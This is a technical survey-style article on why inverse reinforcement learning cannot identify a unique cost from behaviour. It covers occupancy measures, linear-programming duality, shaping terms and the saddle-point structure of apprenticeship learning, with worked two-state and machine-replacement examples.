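# Reward ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning and the use of strongly convex penalties to recover a unique cost

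## Markov decision processes and the inverse problem

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal, expressed as a cost or reward at each step, from its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning solves the opposite problem of finding behaviour that serves a given goal. Many goals explain the same behaviour equally well, so the data alone do not identify a single one. One remedy is to add a strongly convex penalty, which has enough curvature to select exactly one goal.

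### States, actions and costs

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly in an uncertain world. It has a finite set of states s, a finite set of actions a, and a transition law P(s′ | s,a), the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The initial state has distribution ν₀. The agent incurs a cost c(s,a) when it takes action a in state s. Much of the literature instead uses rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed, and maximises them rather than minimising costs.

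A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The discount γ, strictly between 0 and 1, shrinks a cost that falls due t steps from now by the factor γᵗ. The value function of a policy is the expected discounted total from each state:

Vπ(s) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ,aₜ) | s₀ = s ].

The optimal value function V* gives the lowest total cost that any policy can achieve from each state. It satisfies the Bellman equation V*(s) = minₐ { c(s,a) + γE[V*(s′)] }, which balances the immediate cost against expected future costs. Nachum and Dai (2020) note in *Reinforcement Learning via Fenchel-Rockafellar Duality* that at least one optimal policy is always deterministic, choosing a single action in each state, provided the cost does not depend on the policy.

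Suppose a machine is either new or worn, and each month its owner keeps it or replaces it. Keeping a new machine costs nothing, but it is worn the next month. Keeping a worn machine costs 4 in breakdowns, and it stays worn. Replacing either machine costs 3, and the next month's machine is new. With discount factor γ = ½, the optimal policy is to keep new machines and replace worn ones. Its total discounted costs satisfy V(new) = ½V(worn) and V(worn) = 3 + ½V(new), so V(new) = 2 and V(worn) = 4. An owner who never replaces the machine has a total discounted cost of 4 starting from new and 8 starting from worn.

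### Occupancy measures

A policy's total cost is an awkward function of the policy, because changing one action changes which states come up later. The way round this is to describe behaviour by where it spends its time. The normalised occupancy measure of a policy is

μ(s,a) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

the discounted share of time the policy spends on each state-action pair. The factor 1−γ makes the shares sum to one. Multiplying each share by its cost and adding up gives

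⟨μ,c⟩ = Σ μ(s,a) c(s,a) = (1−γ) Σ ν₀(s) Vπ(s),

so expected cost is an inner product, up to the factor 1/(1−γ). If the machine starts new, the optimal owner spends two thirds of discounted time on (new, keep) and one third on (worn, replace). The inner product is ⅓ × 3 = 1, which is indeed half of V(new) = 2. Some authors absorb the factor into the value function itself, among them Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros (2021), in *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, and Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*. Their formulas differ from these only in where 1−γ appears.

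Not every set of shares is possible. Time spent in a state has to come from somewhere, either from starting there or from arriving there:

Σₐ μ(s,a) = (1−γ)ν₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′,a′) μ(s′,a′), for every state s,

where the last sum runs over all pairs (s′,a′). *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) gives this equation its usual name, the Bellman flow constraint. Any nonnegative μ that satisfies it is the occupancy measure of some policy, and dividing μ(s,a) by the total for state s recovers that policy. So nothing is lost in passing from policies to occupancy measures, and the possible ones form a polytope, a region with flat faces and finitely many corners.

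### The linear programme and its dual

Finding the best policy is now a linear programme: minimise ⟨μ,c⟩ over nonnegative μ that satisfy the flow constraint. Every linear programme has a dual, a second programme that bounds the first. Here the dual has one unknown v(s) per state. For any function v of the state, write

(Bv)(s,a) = v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

with the expectation over the next state after action a in s. The dual is to maximise (1−γ) Σ ν₀(s)v(s) subject to Bv ≤ c at every state-action pair. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, state the same pair of programmes for rewards, with the inequality and the two optimisations turned round.

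The constraint requires v(s) to be at most the immediate cost of any action plus the discounted expected value of v at the next state. Any v that satisfies it is at most V*, the optimal expected discounted cost, in every state. The dual problem maximizes v subject to this constraint, and V* is a solution.

Why the two programmes meet takes one line of algebra. The flow constraint implies ⟨μ,Bv⟩ = (1−γ) Σ ν₀(s)v(s), so for any possible μ and any allowed v,

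⟨μ,c⟩ − (1−γ) Σ ν₀(s)v(s) = Σ μ(s,a) [c(s,a) − (Bv)(s,a)].

Each term on the right is a nonnegative share times a nonnegative bracket, so the left side is never negative, and it is zero only if every product is zero. It is zero when v = V* and μ comes from an optimal policy. Hence a policy is optimal exactly when some allowed v makes every product zero, a condition called complementary slackness.

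The bracket c − Bv is the reduced cost of an action. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) uses the term "Bellman slack" for its counterpart in a problem with a fixed last period. When v = V*, the reduced cost is the amount by which the agent's total cost would rise if it took that action once and acted optimally afterwards. By complementary slackness, an optimal expert then uses only actions whose reduced cost is zero. In the machine example, the reduced cost is 0 for keeping a new machine or replacing a worn one, and 2 for replacing a new machine or keeping a worn one.

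For a suboptimal policy, the same sum with v = V* is the suboptimality gap. The owner who never replaces spends half of discounted time on (worn, keep), so the gap is ½ × 2 = 1.

At states the expert never reaches, μ is zero regardless of the reduced costs, so the condition does not constrain them. Junca and Leiva avoid this problem by assuming that every state has a positive starting probability.

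### The inverse problem

The optimality condition relates a cost, an occupancy measure and a function v. Planning fixes the cost and solves for the other two, while the inverse problem fixes the expert's occupancy measure μ_E and looks for a cost c for which a suitable v exists. The inverse problem is therefore to find a cost under which the expert's policy π_E is optimal, given the states, actions, transitions, starting distribution and discount, together with either π_E or a record of the expert's behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) describes the problem as inverse because the record contains states, actions and next states but no rewards.

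Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in a conference abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). Ng and Russell gave the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal and treated three cases: a known policy with a separate reward for each of finitely many states, a known policy with a reward built from features over a possibly infinite state space, and a policy observed only through sampled trajectories. In all three cases they found a large set of rewards that fit the policy, which they called degeneracy. When the problem is stated in terms of costs, this set is the inverse-feasible set.

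One reason to recover the cost, even when the expert's policy is known or can be estimated, is to explain the expert's behaviour. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that Russell had in mind computational models of human and animal behaviour, where nobody can write the objective down in advance. Kang gives more practical examples, such as a health economist who observes physicians choosing treatments and wants to know how they trade risk against benefit.

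Another reason to recover the cost is to predict behaviour when conditions change. A policy is tuned to one environment. Arora and Doshi relay Russell's point that even a slight change in the transitions, such as more noise, can make the old policy useless while the reward stays the same. An analyst who knows the cost can solve the new problem. Economists rely on this heavily. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the case of Denmark, where the tax on new cars had long been among the world's highest and had hardly varied, so past data could not show directly what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax and used them to compute behaviour under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise revenue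 and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Such a forecast depends on the recovered preferences, and a different set that fits the old behaviour equally well might give a different forecast.

A recovered cost also makes it possible to check an agent's aims. An agent can behave correctly in every recorded situation and still pursue a goal that nobody intended. The policy alone describes only what the agent does, but the cost, if it is correct, shows how the agent would trade one outcome against another.

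Apprenticeship learning seeks only a policy that performs as well as the expert under the expert's unknown true cost, and any cost it produces is a means to that end. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their algorithm's policy comes close to the expert's performance even though the algorithm may never recover the expert's reward. Later work formulates the task as a min-max problem over policies and costs. An early success was helicopter flight, where the learned reward had to make the helicopter fly well but did not have to match the pilot's true preferences. According to Arora and Doshi, researchers learned an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights and used the resulting reward to teach a helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

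*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts a control culture, in which researchers take the objective as given and look for a policy that works, with an inference culture, in which they try to recover the objective and get the policy as a by-product. Ambiguity in the cost is the central problem for inference but does little harm to control.

### Convexity, saddle points and conjugates

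A function f is convex if the line segment between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. It is strictly convex if the segment lies strictly above the graph except at its endpoints. It is strongly convex if, for some m > 0, the function f(x) − (m/2)x² is convex, so f curves upward at least as much as the quadratic (m/2)x². With several variables, the squared length of x replaces x². A function is concave if its negative is convex.

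Three functions of one variable separate the definitions.

| Function | Convex | Strictly convex | Strongly convex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| \|x\| | yes | no | no |
| x⁴ | yes | yes | no |
| x² | yes | yes | yes, with m = 2 |

The function |x| has a unique minimiser at 0, but subtracting x gives a function that is zero, its minimum, for every x ≥ 0. A strictly convex function has at most one minimiser, even after a linear term is added, because the point halfway between two minimisers would have a lower value than both. It may have none, as with eˣ. A continuous strongly convex function on a nonempty closed convex set has exactly one minimiser.

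Getting close to the lowest value locates the minimiser less precisely for x⁴ than for x², because the curvature of x⁴ is 12x², which vanishes at 0. A solver that gets within 0.0001 of the lowest value can be 0.1 away from the minimiser of x⁴, but at most 0.01 away from that of x².

A min-max problem has two players. One picks x to make L(x,y) small, the other picks y to make it large. A saddle point is a pair (x\*,y\*) from which neither gains by moving alone:

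L(x\*,y) ≤ L(x\*,y\*) ≤ L(x,y\*) for all x and y.

When a saddle point exists, the result is the same whichever player moves first. A saddle point always exists if L is continuous, convex in x and concave in y, and both players choose from closed, bounded, convex sets. Without concavity in y, it may not exist. For example, L = (x−y)² is convex in y, and if both players choose from the interval [0,1], the minimiser can hold L to ¼ when moving first and to 0 when moving second.

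The linear programme for an MDP is itself such a game. Let one player choose μ ≥ 0 to minimise, and the other choose v to maximise,

(1−γ) Σ ν₀(s)v(s) + ⟨μ, c − Bv⟩.

If μ violates the flow constraint at some state, the player choosing v can drive the total to infinity by making v extreme at that state, so the minimiser must satisfy the constraint. An optimal occupancy measure and V\* together form a saddle point.

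The last tool is the convex conjugate, which Nachum and Dai define as

f\*(y) = maxₓ { xy − f(x) }.

If y is the payment per unit of x and f(x) is the cost of supplying x, then the conjugate f\*(y) is the largest net gain, xy − f(x), over all x. For f(x) = ½x², the best x is y and the conjugate is ½y². For f(x) = ¼x⁴, the best x is the cube root of y, so raising y from 0 to 0.001 moves the best x by 0.1. For f(x) = |x|, the best x is 0 when y lies strictly between −1 and 1, but at y = 1 every x ≥ 0 is equally good. Strong convexity rules out both this extreme sensitivity and the ties. For f(x) = αx² with α > 0, the best x is y/(2α) and the conjugate is y²/(4α), so doubling α halves the best x.

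## Why many costs explain the same behaviour

With the expert's occupancy measure held fixed, complementary slackness describes every cost under which the expert is optimal.

### Deriving the inverse-feasible set

By that condition, some function v of the state must leave the reduced cost c − Bv nonnegative everywhere and zero wherever μ_E is positive. Call this reduced cost λ, the slack. Then

c = Bv + λ, with λ ≥ 0 everywhere and λ(s,a) = 0 wherever μ_E(s,a) > 0.

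Conversely, the expert is optimal under the sum of any v and any λ that obeys the two rules. The inverse-feasible set consists of all such sums in the allowed class of costs. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) uses the same formula for rewards over a fixed number of periods, but subtracts the slack instead of adding it. Papers on rewards call this set the feasible reward set, a notion that *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) credits to *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021).

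If the expert visits every state, a feasible cost splits into v and λ in only one way. The slack λ is zero on the expert's actions, so v(s) equals the immediate cost of the expert's action plus the discounted expected v at the next state. So v is the expert's value function, which in turn determines λ.

### A two-state example

Consider an example with two states, 1 and 2, two actions, stay and move, and γ = ½. Either action costs 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and stays there. This policy is optimal, with values V(1) = 1 and V(2) = 0. Subtracting the shaping term for v = (1, 0) from the cost gives the slack.

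| | Stay in 1 | Move from 1 | Stay in 2 | Move from 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost c | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shaping term Bv | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Slack λ | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Now suppose an analyst sees only the behaviour. Write v₁ and v₂ for the two values of v, p for the slack on staying in 1, and q for the slack on moving from 2. Every feasible cost has the form

- c(1,stay) = ½v₁ + p
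- c(1,move) = v₁ − ½v₂
- c(2,stay) = ½v₂
- c(2,move) = v₂ − ½v₁ + q

with v₁ and v₂ free and p, q ≥ 0. A cost here is a list of four numbers, and there are four quantities to vary, so the feasible costs fill a solid region of cost space. Solving for p and q turns the description into two inequalities:

2c(1,stay) ≥ c(1,move) + c(2,stay) and 2c(2,move) + c(1,move) ≥ 3c(2,stay).

The first condition compares staying in state 1 forever with leaving at once, and the second compares staying in state 2 forever with making one excursion to state 1. Perfect knowledge of the expert's policy yields only these two conditions. Measured by angle, a little over a quarter of all directions in cost space satisfy both.

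### Scale, constants and shaping terms

Multiplying c by a positive number k multiplies v and λ by k, so kc is feasible whenever c is. This only changes the unit of cost, but the suboptimality gap G(c) also scales with k, so a gap of 0.1 means little until the scale is fixed. Kim and colleagues look for rewards under which each demonstrator falls short of optimal by at most a stated amount, so they fix the scale by requiring the rewards to be nonnegative and sum to one.

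Adding a constant k to every cost corresponds to adding k/(1−γ) to v in every state. Every policy's total cost then rises by k/(1−γ).

Constants are a special case of shaping terms. A shaping term never affects a choice because it adds the same amount to the expected total cost of every policy that starts from the same state. Along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, it adds v(sₜ) − γv(sₜ₊₁) at step t. When these amounts are discounted and summed, the second part of each cancels the first part of the next, leaving only v(s₀).

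Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved this result for designers who add rewards to guide a learning agent. They called v a potential function, and the technique is now known as potential shaping. They traced some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to bonuses that do not come from a potential. For example, if a designer gives a bonus for each step towards a goal and no penalty for steps away, the agent can collect reward by walking back and forth. They also proved a converse, that any change to the rewards other than potential shaping and positive scaling can make the agent behave suboptimally in some environment.

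The property that lets a designer add a shaping term without changing how policies rank also prevents an analyst from identifying the true cost from behaviour. In the two-state example, the true cost penalises being in state 1. Removing the shaping term leaves a cost that penalises neither state in itself, only the actions of staying in 1 and moving from 2, at ½ each. Both costs rank every policy identically, so no record of an agent's behaviour in this environment could show which one it has.

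### Slack and unvisited states

Ng, Harada and Russell proved the converse for a designer who knows nothing about the transitions. When the transitions are known, other changes to the cost also keep the expert's behaviour optimal, because the slack on actions the expert never takes can be any nonnegative number. In the example, raising p from 0.5 to 2 raises the cost of staying in state 1 from 1 to 2.5, and the expert still moves. The behaviour shows that the expert avoids an action, but not how much worse that action is.

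An action the expert never takes may be just as good as the ones the expert does take, because optimality requires only that the expert's policy be among the best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) considers an expert who takes every optimal action with positive probability. An analyst who knows this about the expert can conclude that every other action is worse by some positive margin, but cannot tell how large that margin is.

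How often an optimal expert takes each action adds no information beyond which actions it takes. Metelli and colleagues point out that such an expert takes only optimal actions, so a 90–10 split between two actions leads to the same feasible set as a 50–50 split. An expert who sometimes takes suboptimal actions, and takes worse ones less often, does reveal how much worse they are. However, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that even then, shaping terms cannot be identified from the expert's behaviour.

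At a state the expert never reaches, the slack is free on every action, including the one the expert would have chosen, so the costs there are almost arbitrary. The only restriction, as Skalse and colleagues explain, is that the expert must not gain by going to an attractive unvisited state, so the actions that lead to it must cost enough to offset its benefit. Suppose the process always starts in state 2, where staying costs 0, and the expert always stays, so state 1 is never observed. If an analyst assigns a cost of −10, a large benefit, to each step in state 1, remaining there forever is worth 20, or 10 after one step's discount. Staying in state 2 is still optimal provided that moving to state 1 costs at least 10.

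Whether unvisited states add to the ambiguity depends on whether the analyst has the expert's full policy or only recorded demonstrations. A full policy specifies an action in every state, and Metelli and colleagues require each of those actions to be optimal. Lazzati and colleagues use a looser definition that fits demonstrations, under which the expert need only achieve the lowest expected cost from the starting distribution.

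### The zero cost and degeneracy

Setting v = 0 and λ = 0 gives c = 0, so the zero cost belongs to every expert's inverse-feasible set whenever the allowed class contains it. Every policy is optimal under the zero cost, so it does not explain the expert's behaviour. The same is true of every pure shaping term.

This is the extreme form of the degeneracy that Ng and Russell found in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They proposed choosing, from all the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as far as possible from the alternatives. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their linear programme for rewards that depend only on the state. The programme maximises the sum, over all states, of the margin by which the expert's action beats the next best, minus a multiple of the summed absolute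 rewards. The rewards must be bounded and must make the expert optimal.

Others use a constraint to exclude degenerate solutions. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Lee and Terekhov, 2015), a paper on linear programmes in general, requires the absolute values of the costs to sum to one. This rules out the zero cost but still allows nonzero constant costs. Kim and colleagues note that their own normalisation also allows a constant reward, and that a linear programming solver may return it, depending on the objective and how the solver breaks ties.

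Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024) impose a stronger constraint in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*. They require the total slack over all state-action pairs to equal one, and prove that this excludes every constant cost. If there are finitely many states and the expert visits all of them, the constraint also excludes every pure shaping term for the same reason, since such a cost has no slack. Much ambiguity still remains. In the two-state example, the constraint is p + q = 1, so v₁ and v₂ remain free and p can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

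### Redundant features and restricted classes

In large problems the analyst usually assumes the cost is a weighted sum of known features, c = Σ wⱼφⱼ, and looks for the weights. If one feature is a combination of the others, many sets of weights give the same cost. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes ambiguity from how the reward is represented, which it treats as superficial, from ambiguity that observing the agent in other environments can remove. Kamoutsi and colleagues avoid redundant features by assuming theirs are linearly independent.

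Even when features are linearly independent, different weights can explain the same behaviour, because a combination of features may equal a shaping term. Suppose one feature is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, and the other is the reverse. Neither is a multiple of the other, but they sum to the constant 1, so raising both weights by the same amount does not change any choice. The cost c is w₁ in state 1 and w₂ in state 2. Both inequalities from the example then reduce to w₁ ≥ w₂, so the expert's behaviour can show only that state 1 costs at least as much as state 2.

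Requiring the cost to depend only on the state shrinks the feasible set, sometimes too far. An expert who moves in both states, and so alternates forever, is optimal under a state-only cost only if w₁ = w₂, which would make every policy optimal. If the cost may also depend on the action, many costs make alternating strictly best. Komanduru and Honorio describe state-only problems in which no nonzero reward fits the expert's policy. This cannot happen when the transition probabilities are exact, because a constant reward always fits, but the alternating expert shows that constant rewards may be the only ones that do.

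A restriction can also leave exactly one answer by accident. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi, 2026) gives an example with two unknown coefficients in which the compatible objectives fill a two-dimensional wedge. Requiring both coefficients to be nonnegative and to sum to one reduces the wedge to a single point. The observed decision contributed little to this uniqueness, and a different normalisation would have left infinitely many answers.

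### The geometry

The expert is optimal under a cost c when no occupancy measure μ has a lower expected cost than the expert's, μ_E, that is, when ⟨μ − μ_E, c⟩ ≥ 0 for every possible μ. Each μ gives one linear inequality on c with no constant term, so the costs that satisfy all of them form a closed convex cone. This set contains every nonnegative multiple of each member and the sum of any two, so if the expert is optimal under two costs, it is also optimal under their average.

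In the two-state example the possible occupancy measures can be drawn on paper. Let the process start in either state with probability ½. Let x be the share of discounted time spent on (1,stay) and y the share spent on (2,move). The flow constraint fixes the other two shares, so each policy is a point (x, y). The possible points fill a quadrilateral whose corners are the four deterministic policies:

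| Policy | x | y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Move from 1, stay in 2 (the expert) | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | ½ | 0 |
| Always move | 0 | ½ |
| Stay in 1, move from 2 | ¾ | ¼ |

The cost of a policy at (x, y) exceeds the expert's by px + qy. The values v₁ and v₂ don't affect this difference because shaping terms are perpendicular to the plane of the drawing. The expert is at a corner, which is a minimum-cost point for every choice of p, q ≥ 0.

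An expert who mixes the two actions in state 1 but always stays in state 2 lies on the edge between the first two corners. This expert is optimal only if both ends of the edge cost the same, which forces p = 0 and leaves q free. An expert who mixes the actions in both states lies in the interior and is optimal only if all policies cost the same. This requires p = q = 0, so the feasible costs are exactly the shaping terms.

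The same count works for any problem with |S| states and |A| actions, provided the expert visits every state. Shaping terms contribute |S| dimensions, one for each value of v, and each action the expert never takes in a state contributes one more. A deterministic expert leaves |A| − 1 untaken actions in each state, so the total is |S| + |S|(|A| − 1) = |S||A|, the full dimension of cost space. An expert that takes every action with positive probability in every state leaves only the |S| dimensions from shaping.

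Chan and colleagues show that in a linear programme whose feasible region has full dimension, no nonzero cost makes an interior point optimal. The flow constraint, however, confines occupancy measures to a flat slice of a larger space. Shaping terms are the costs perpendicular to that slice, so they are the only nonzero costs that make an occupancy measure optimal when it lies in the interior of the feasible region relative to the slice.

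The expert in this kind of problem is usually deterministic. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that if a linear programme has a bounded feasible region and its cost is drawn from a distribution with a density, the optimum is a single corner with probability one. Their result also implies that watching the same decision again cannot shrink the cone of costs that explain it, because that cone depends only on the corner. More demonstrations give a better estimate of μ_E, but even the exact μ_E is consistent with infinitely many costs.

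### Fixed and changed environments

How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the analyst wants to predict. Changes of scale, constants and shaping terms preserve the ranking of all policies, so they are harmless as long as the states, transitions and discount stay the same. Redundant features are harmless because they do not change the cost. Ambiguity about costs in unvisited states is harmless as long as the agent has no reason to go there.

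An agent that optimises the recovered cost will copy the expert if the slack is strictly positive on every action the expert avoids. If the slack is zero for one of those actions, the agent may take it even though it is bad under the true cost. The size of the slack also matters for an agent that does not fully optimise. Under the true cost, always staying and always moving are each ¼ worse than the expert. Raising p to 2 makes always staying 1 worse than the expert, and a learner limited to these two policies would then prefer always moving.

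Changing the environment reveals most of these differences. Suppose we swap the effects of the two actions in state 1, so that "stay" takes the agent to state 2 and "move" leaves it where it is. All six costs below fit the expert's original behaviour.

| Cost | Stay in 1 | Move from 1 | Stay in 2 | Move from 2 | Prediction in state 1 after rewiring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True cost | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | goes to state 2 |
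| Tripled | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | goes to state 2 |
| Constant 5 added | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | goes to state 2 |
| Shaping term removed | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | remains in state 1 |
| Slack p raised to 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | remains in state 1 |
| Zero cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

Scale and constants are still harmless when the transitions change, although in a process that can end, a constant cost per step would give the agent a reason to finish early. The shaping term fails because (Bv)(s,a) averages over next states using the old transitions. Under new transitions that average is wrong, and the error acts as a real cost. Slack fails once it is large enough. With v = (1, 0), the prediction is right for any p below 1.5 and wrong for any p above it, and the original behaviour is equally consistent with both.

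The analyst's costs for unvisited states are close to guesses, so they become a problem once the agent can reach those states. Even redundant features can cause problems if they coincide in all the old states but differ in new ones.

Letting the cost depend on the next state s′ prevents shaping from causing wrong predictions when the transitions change, but it introduces another ambiguity. The shaping term v(s) − γv(s′) cancels along every path whatever the transitions are, so the stripped cost in this form predicts the rewired behaviour correctly. However, the old behaviour depends only on the average cost of each action over its next states. The analyst can therefore raise the cost for one next state and lower it for another to compensate without affecting the fit, and can assign any cost to a transition that never occurs. Skalse and colleagues prove that, as a result, for any values chosen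 for the state-action pairs whose transitions have changed, some reward fits the old environment perfectly and has those values as its averages under the new transitions.

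## The saddle-point problem and why its solution is not unique

The inverse-feasible set compares the expert with every other policy: no occupancy measure μ may have a lower expected cost than μ_E. Apprenticeship learning turns this comparison into a game. One player chooses a policy with occupancy measure μ, the other chooses a cost c from an allowed class C, and the payoff is

L(μ,c) = ⟨μ − μ_E, c⟩,

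the amount by which the policy costs more than the expert's. The policy player wants this low and the cost player wants it high, so the problem is

min over μ, max over c in C, of ⟨μ − μ_E, c⟩.

If C is closed, bounded and convex, a saddle point exists, and its policy half is the apprentice policy.

The policy player can always copy the expert and get zero, so the value of the game is never positive. If the cost player moves first and picks c, the policy player's best reply is an optimal policy for c. The payoff is then −G(c), so the cost player chooses a cost with the smallest suboptimality gap G(c). The value is therefore zero if the expert is optimal under some cost in C. Otherwise it is negative, and the apprentice beats the expert by at least the magnitude of the value under every cost in C.

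### From feature matching to a linear programme

Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm plays a version of this game in rounds. The reward is a weighted sum of k known features, and the weight vector has length at most one. Each round finds the weights under which the expert beats all the policies found so far by the widest margin, then computes an optimal policy for those weights and adds it to the list. The algorithm stops when the margin falls to ε. Some mixture of the listed policies then has expected discounted feature totals within ε of the expert's. This match alone guarantees that the mixture performs within ε of the expert under any weight vector of length at most one.

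Syed and Schapire made the game explicit in their 2007 paper, *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*. They required the weights to be nonnegative and sum to one, so the weights form a probability distribution over features, just as a mixed policy is a distribution over deterministic policies. The problem then becomes a zero-sum matrix game with a row for each feature and a column for each deterministic policy, so von Neumann's minmax theorem applies.

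Fixing the signs of the weights also specifies for the learner which features are good and which are bad. In a driving simulator, Syed and Schapire used an expert who drove slowly and tried to hit other cars and leave the road, with 2.23 collisions and 8 off-road events per second. Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced both rates. Syed and Schapire's algorithm drove at medium speed with no collisions and stayed on the road, because the signs of the features were enough to show that the expert was bad.

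The matrix has far too many columns to write out, but occupancy measures make this unnecessary. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, replaced the game with a single linear programme. If C consists of the weighted averages of known costs c₁, …, c_k, the cost player can always do as well by putting all the weight on one of them, the one on which the policy does worst relative to the expert. In terms of costs, the programme is to minimise ε subject to

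⟨μ − μ_E, cᵢ⟩ ≤ ε for every i,

with μ nonnegative and satisfying the flow constraint. In their experiments this ran up to a hundred times faster than the earlier algorithm. Its solution is a policy, and it gives no cost.

### The dual programme

The cost reappears in the dual, which Kamoutsi and colleagues derived in 2021. Write c_w for the weighted average Σ wᵢcᵢ. The unknowns are the weights w and one number v(s) per state, and the problem amounts to minimising

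Σ μ_E(s,a) [c_w(s,a) − (Bv)(s,a)] subject to Bv ≤ c_w.

For fixed weights, the best v is the optimal value function for c_w, and the sum is then the suboptimality gap G(c_w). The dual therefore finds a cost in the class with the smallest gap. If the expert is optimal under some costs in the class, the smallest gap is zero, and the dual solutions are exactly these costs, each paired with its optimal value function. The true cost is among them, but the dual does not distinguish it from the others. Junca and Leiva extended the result from averages of a fixed list to any convex class of costs.

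If the expert is not optimal under any cost in the class, the dual solutions are the costs under which the expert is closest to optimal. Kamoutsi and colleagues prove that the apprentice policy is optimal under each of them. The apprentice's payoff is at most the value of the game, whichever cost in the class is chosen. No policy can get a payoff below that value under a dual solution, so the apprentice's payoff there is the lowest possible.

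### The cost as a multiplier

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, start from a different problem, finding a policy whose occupancy measure μ equals the expert's, μ_E, at every state-action pair. Lagrange's method replaces each of these constraints with a term that multiplies the difference μ(s,a) − μ_E(s,a) by a multiplier c(s,a). The sum of these terms, Σ c(s,a)[μ(s,a) − μ_E(s,a)], is the payoff of the game, which the policy player minimizes. The multipliers thus form a cost function, and inverse reinforcement learning is the dual of occupancy matching.

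Many older algorithms repeatedly solve a full reinforcement learning problem in an inner loop, and Ho and Ermon interpret them as dual ascent. In each iteration, the algorithm finds the optimal policy for a fixed cost function. It then raises the cost of state-action pairs that the policy visits more often than the expert does and lowers the cost of those it visits less often.

Ho and Ermon also add an entropy term that favours random policies. Without it, the valid multipliers are exactly the inverse-feasible costs. They are not unique because the matching constraints are not independent. Every policy's occupancy measure already satisfies the flow constraint, which has one equation per state, so |S| of the matching constraints follow from the rest. The multipliers can therefore shift between redundant constraints without changing the difference between any policy's total cost and the expert's.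 These shifts are the shaping terms. The slack consists of increases in the multipliers where the expert's occupancy is zero. No policy can have a lower occupancy there, so these increases give the policy player no reason to deviate from the expert's behaviour.

### Faces and products

The payoff is linear in μ when c is fixed, and linear in c when μ is fixed. A linear function on a polytope reaches its optimum at a single corner or, if several corners tie, at every point of the face that joins them. When μ = μ_E, the payoff is zero for every cost, so every cost in the class is optimal for the cost player. The only other condition for a saddle point is that the policy player cannot gain by moving away from μ_E, which is the definition of inverse feasibility for c. The expert's policy therefore forms a saddle point with every inverse-feasible cost in the class, and with no other cost.

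Restricting the class of costs rarely makes the solution unique. Suppose the expert's policy is the only optimal one under the true cost. Every other deterministic policy then has a strictly higher cost, and there are finitely many of them, so the expert remains optimal after any small enough change to the cost function. Any convex class that contains the true cost and at least one other cost therefore contains infinitely many costs under which the expert is optimal.

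The saddle points also have a simple structure. If (μ₁,c₁) and (μ₂,c₂) are both saddle points, then

L(μ₁,c₂) ≤ L(μ₁,c₁) ≤ L(μ₂,c₁) ≤ L(μ₂,c₂) ≤ L(μ₁,c₂).

The first and third inequalities hold because the cost player cannot gain by changing its choice, and the other two hold because the policy player cannot. The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all its terms are equal, and (μ₁,c₂) and (μ₂,c₁) are also saddle points. The set of saddle points is thus the product of a convex set of policies and a convex set of costs. In the linear programmes of Kamoutsi and colleagues, any primal solution can be combined with any dual solution. Knowing which apprentice policy an algorithm returned therefore does not narrow down the cost.

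The two-state example has many saddle points. As before, x and y are the shares of discounted time spent on staying in 1 and moving from 2, and the expert has x = y = 0. Suppose the only feature is staying in state 1, with a weight w between −1 and 1, so that the payoff is wx. The cost player can answer any positive x with w = 1, so the policy player must choose x = 0, but y can be anything from 0 to ½. Any w from 0 to 1 keeps the policy player at x = 0. Every combination of these y and w values, with x = 0, is therefore a saddle point.

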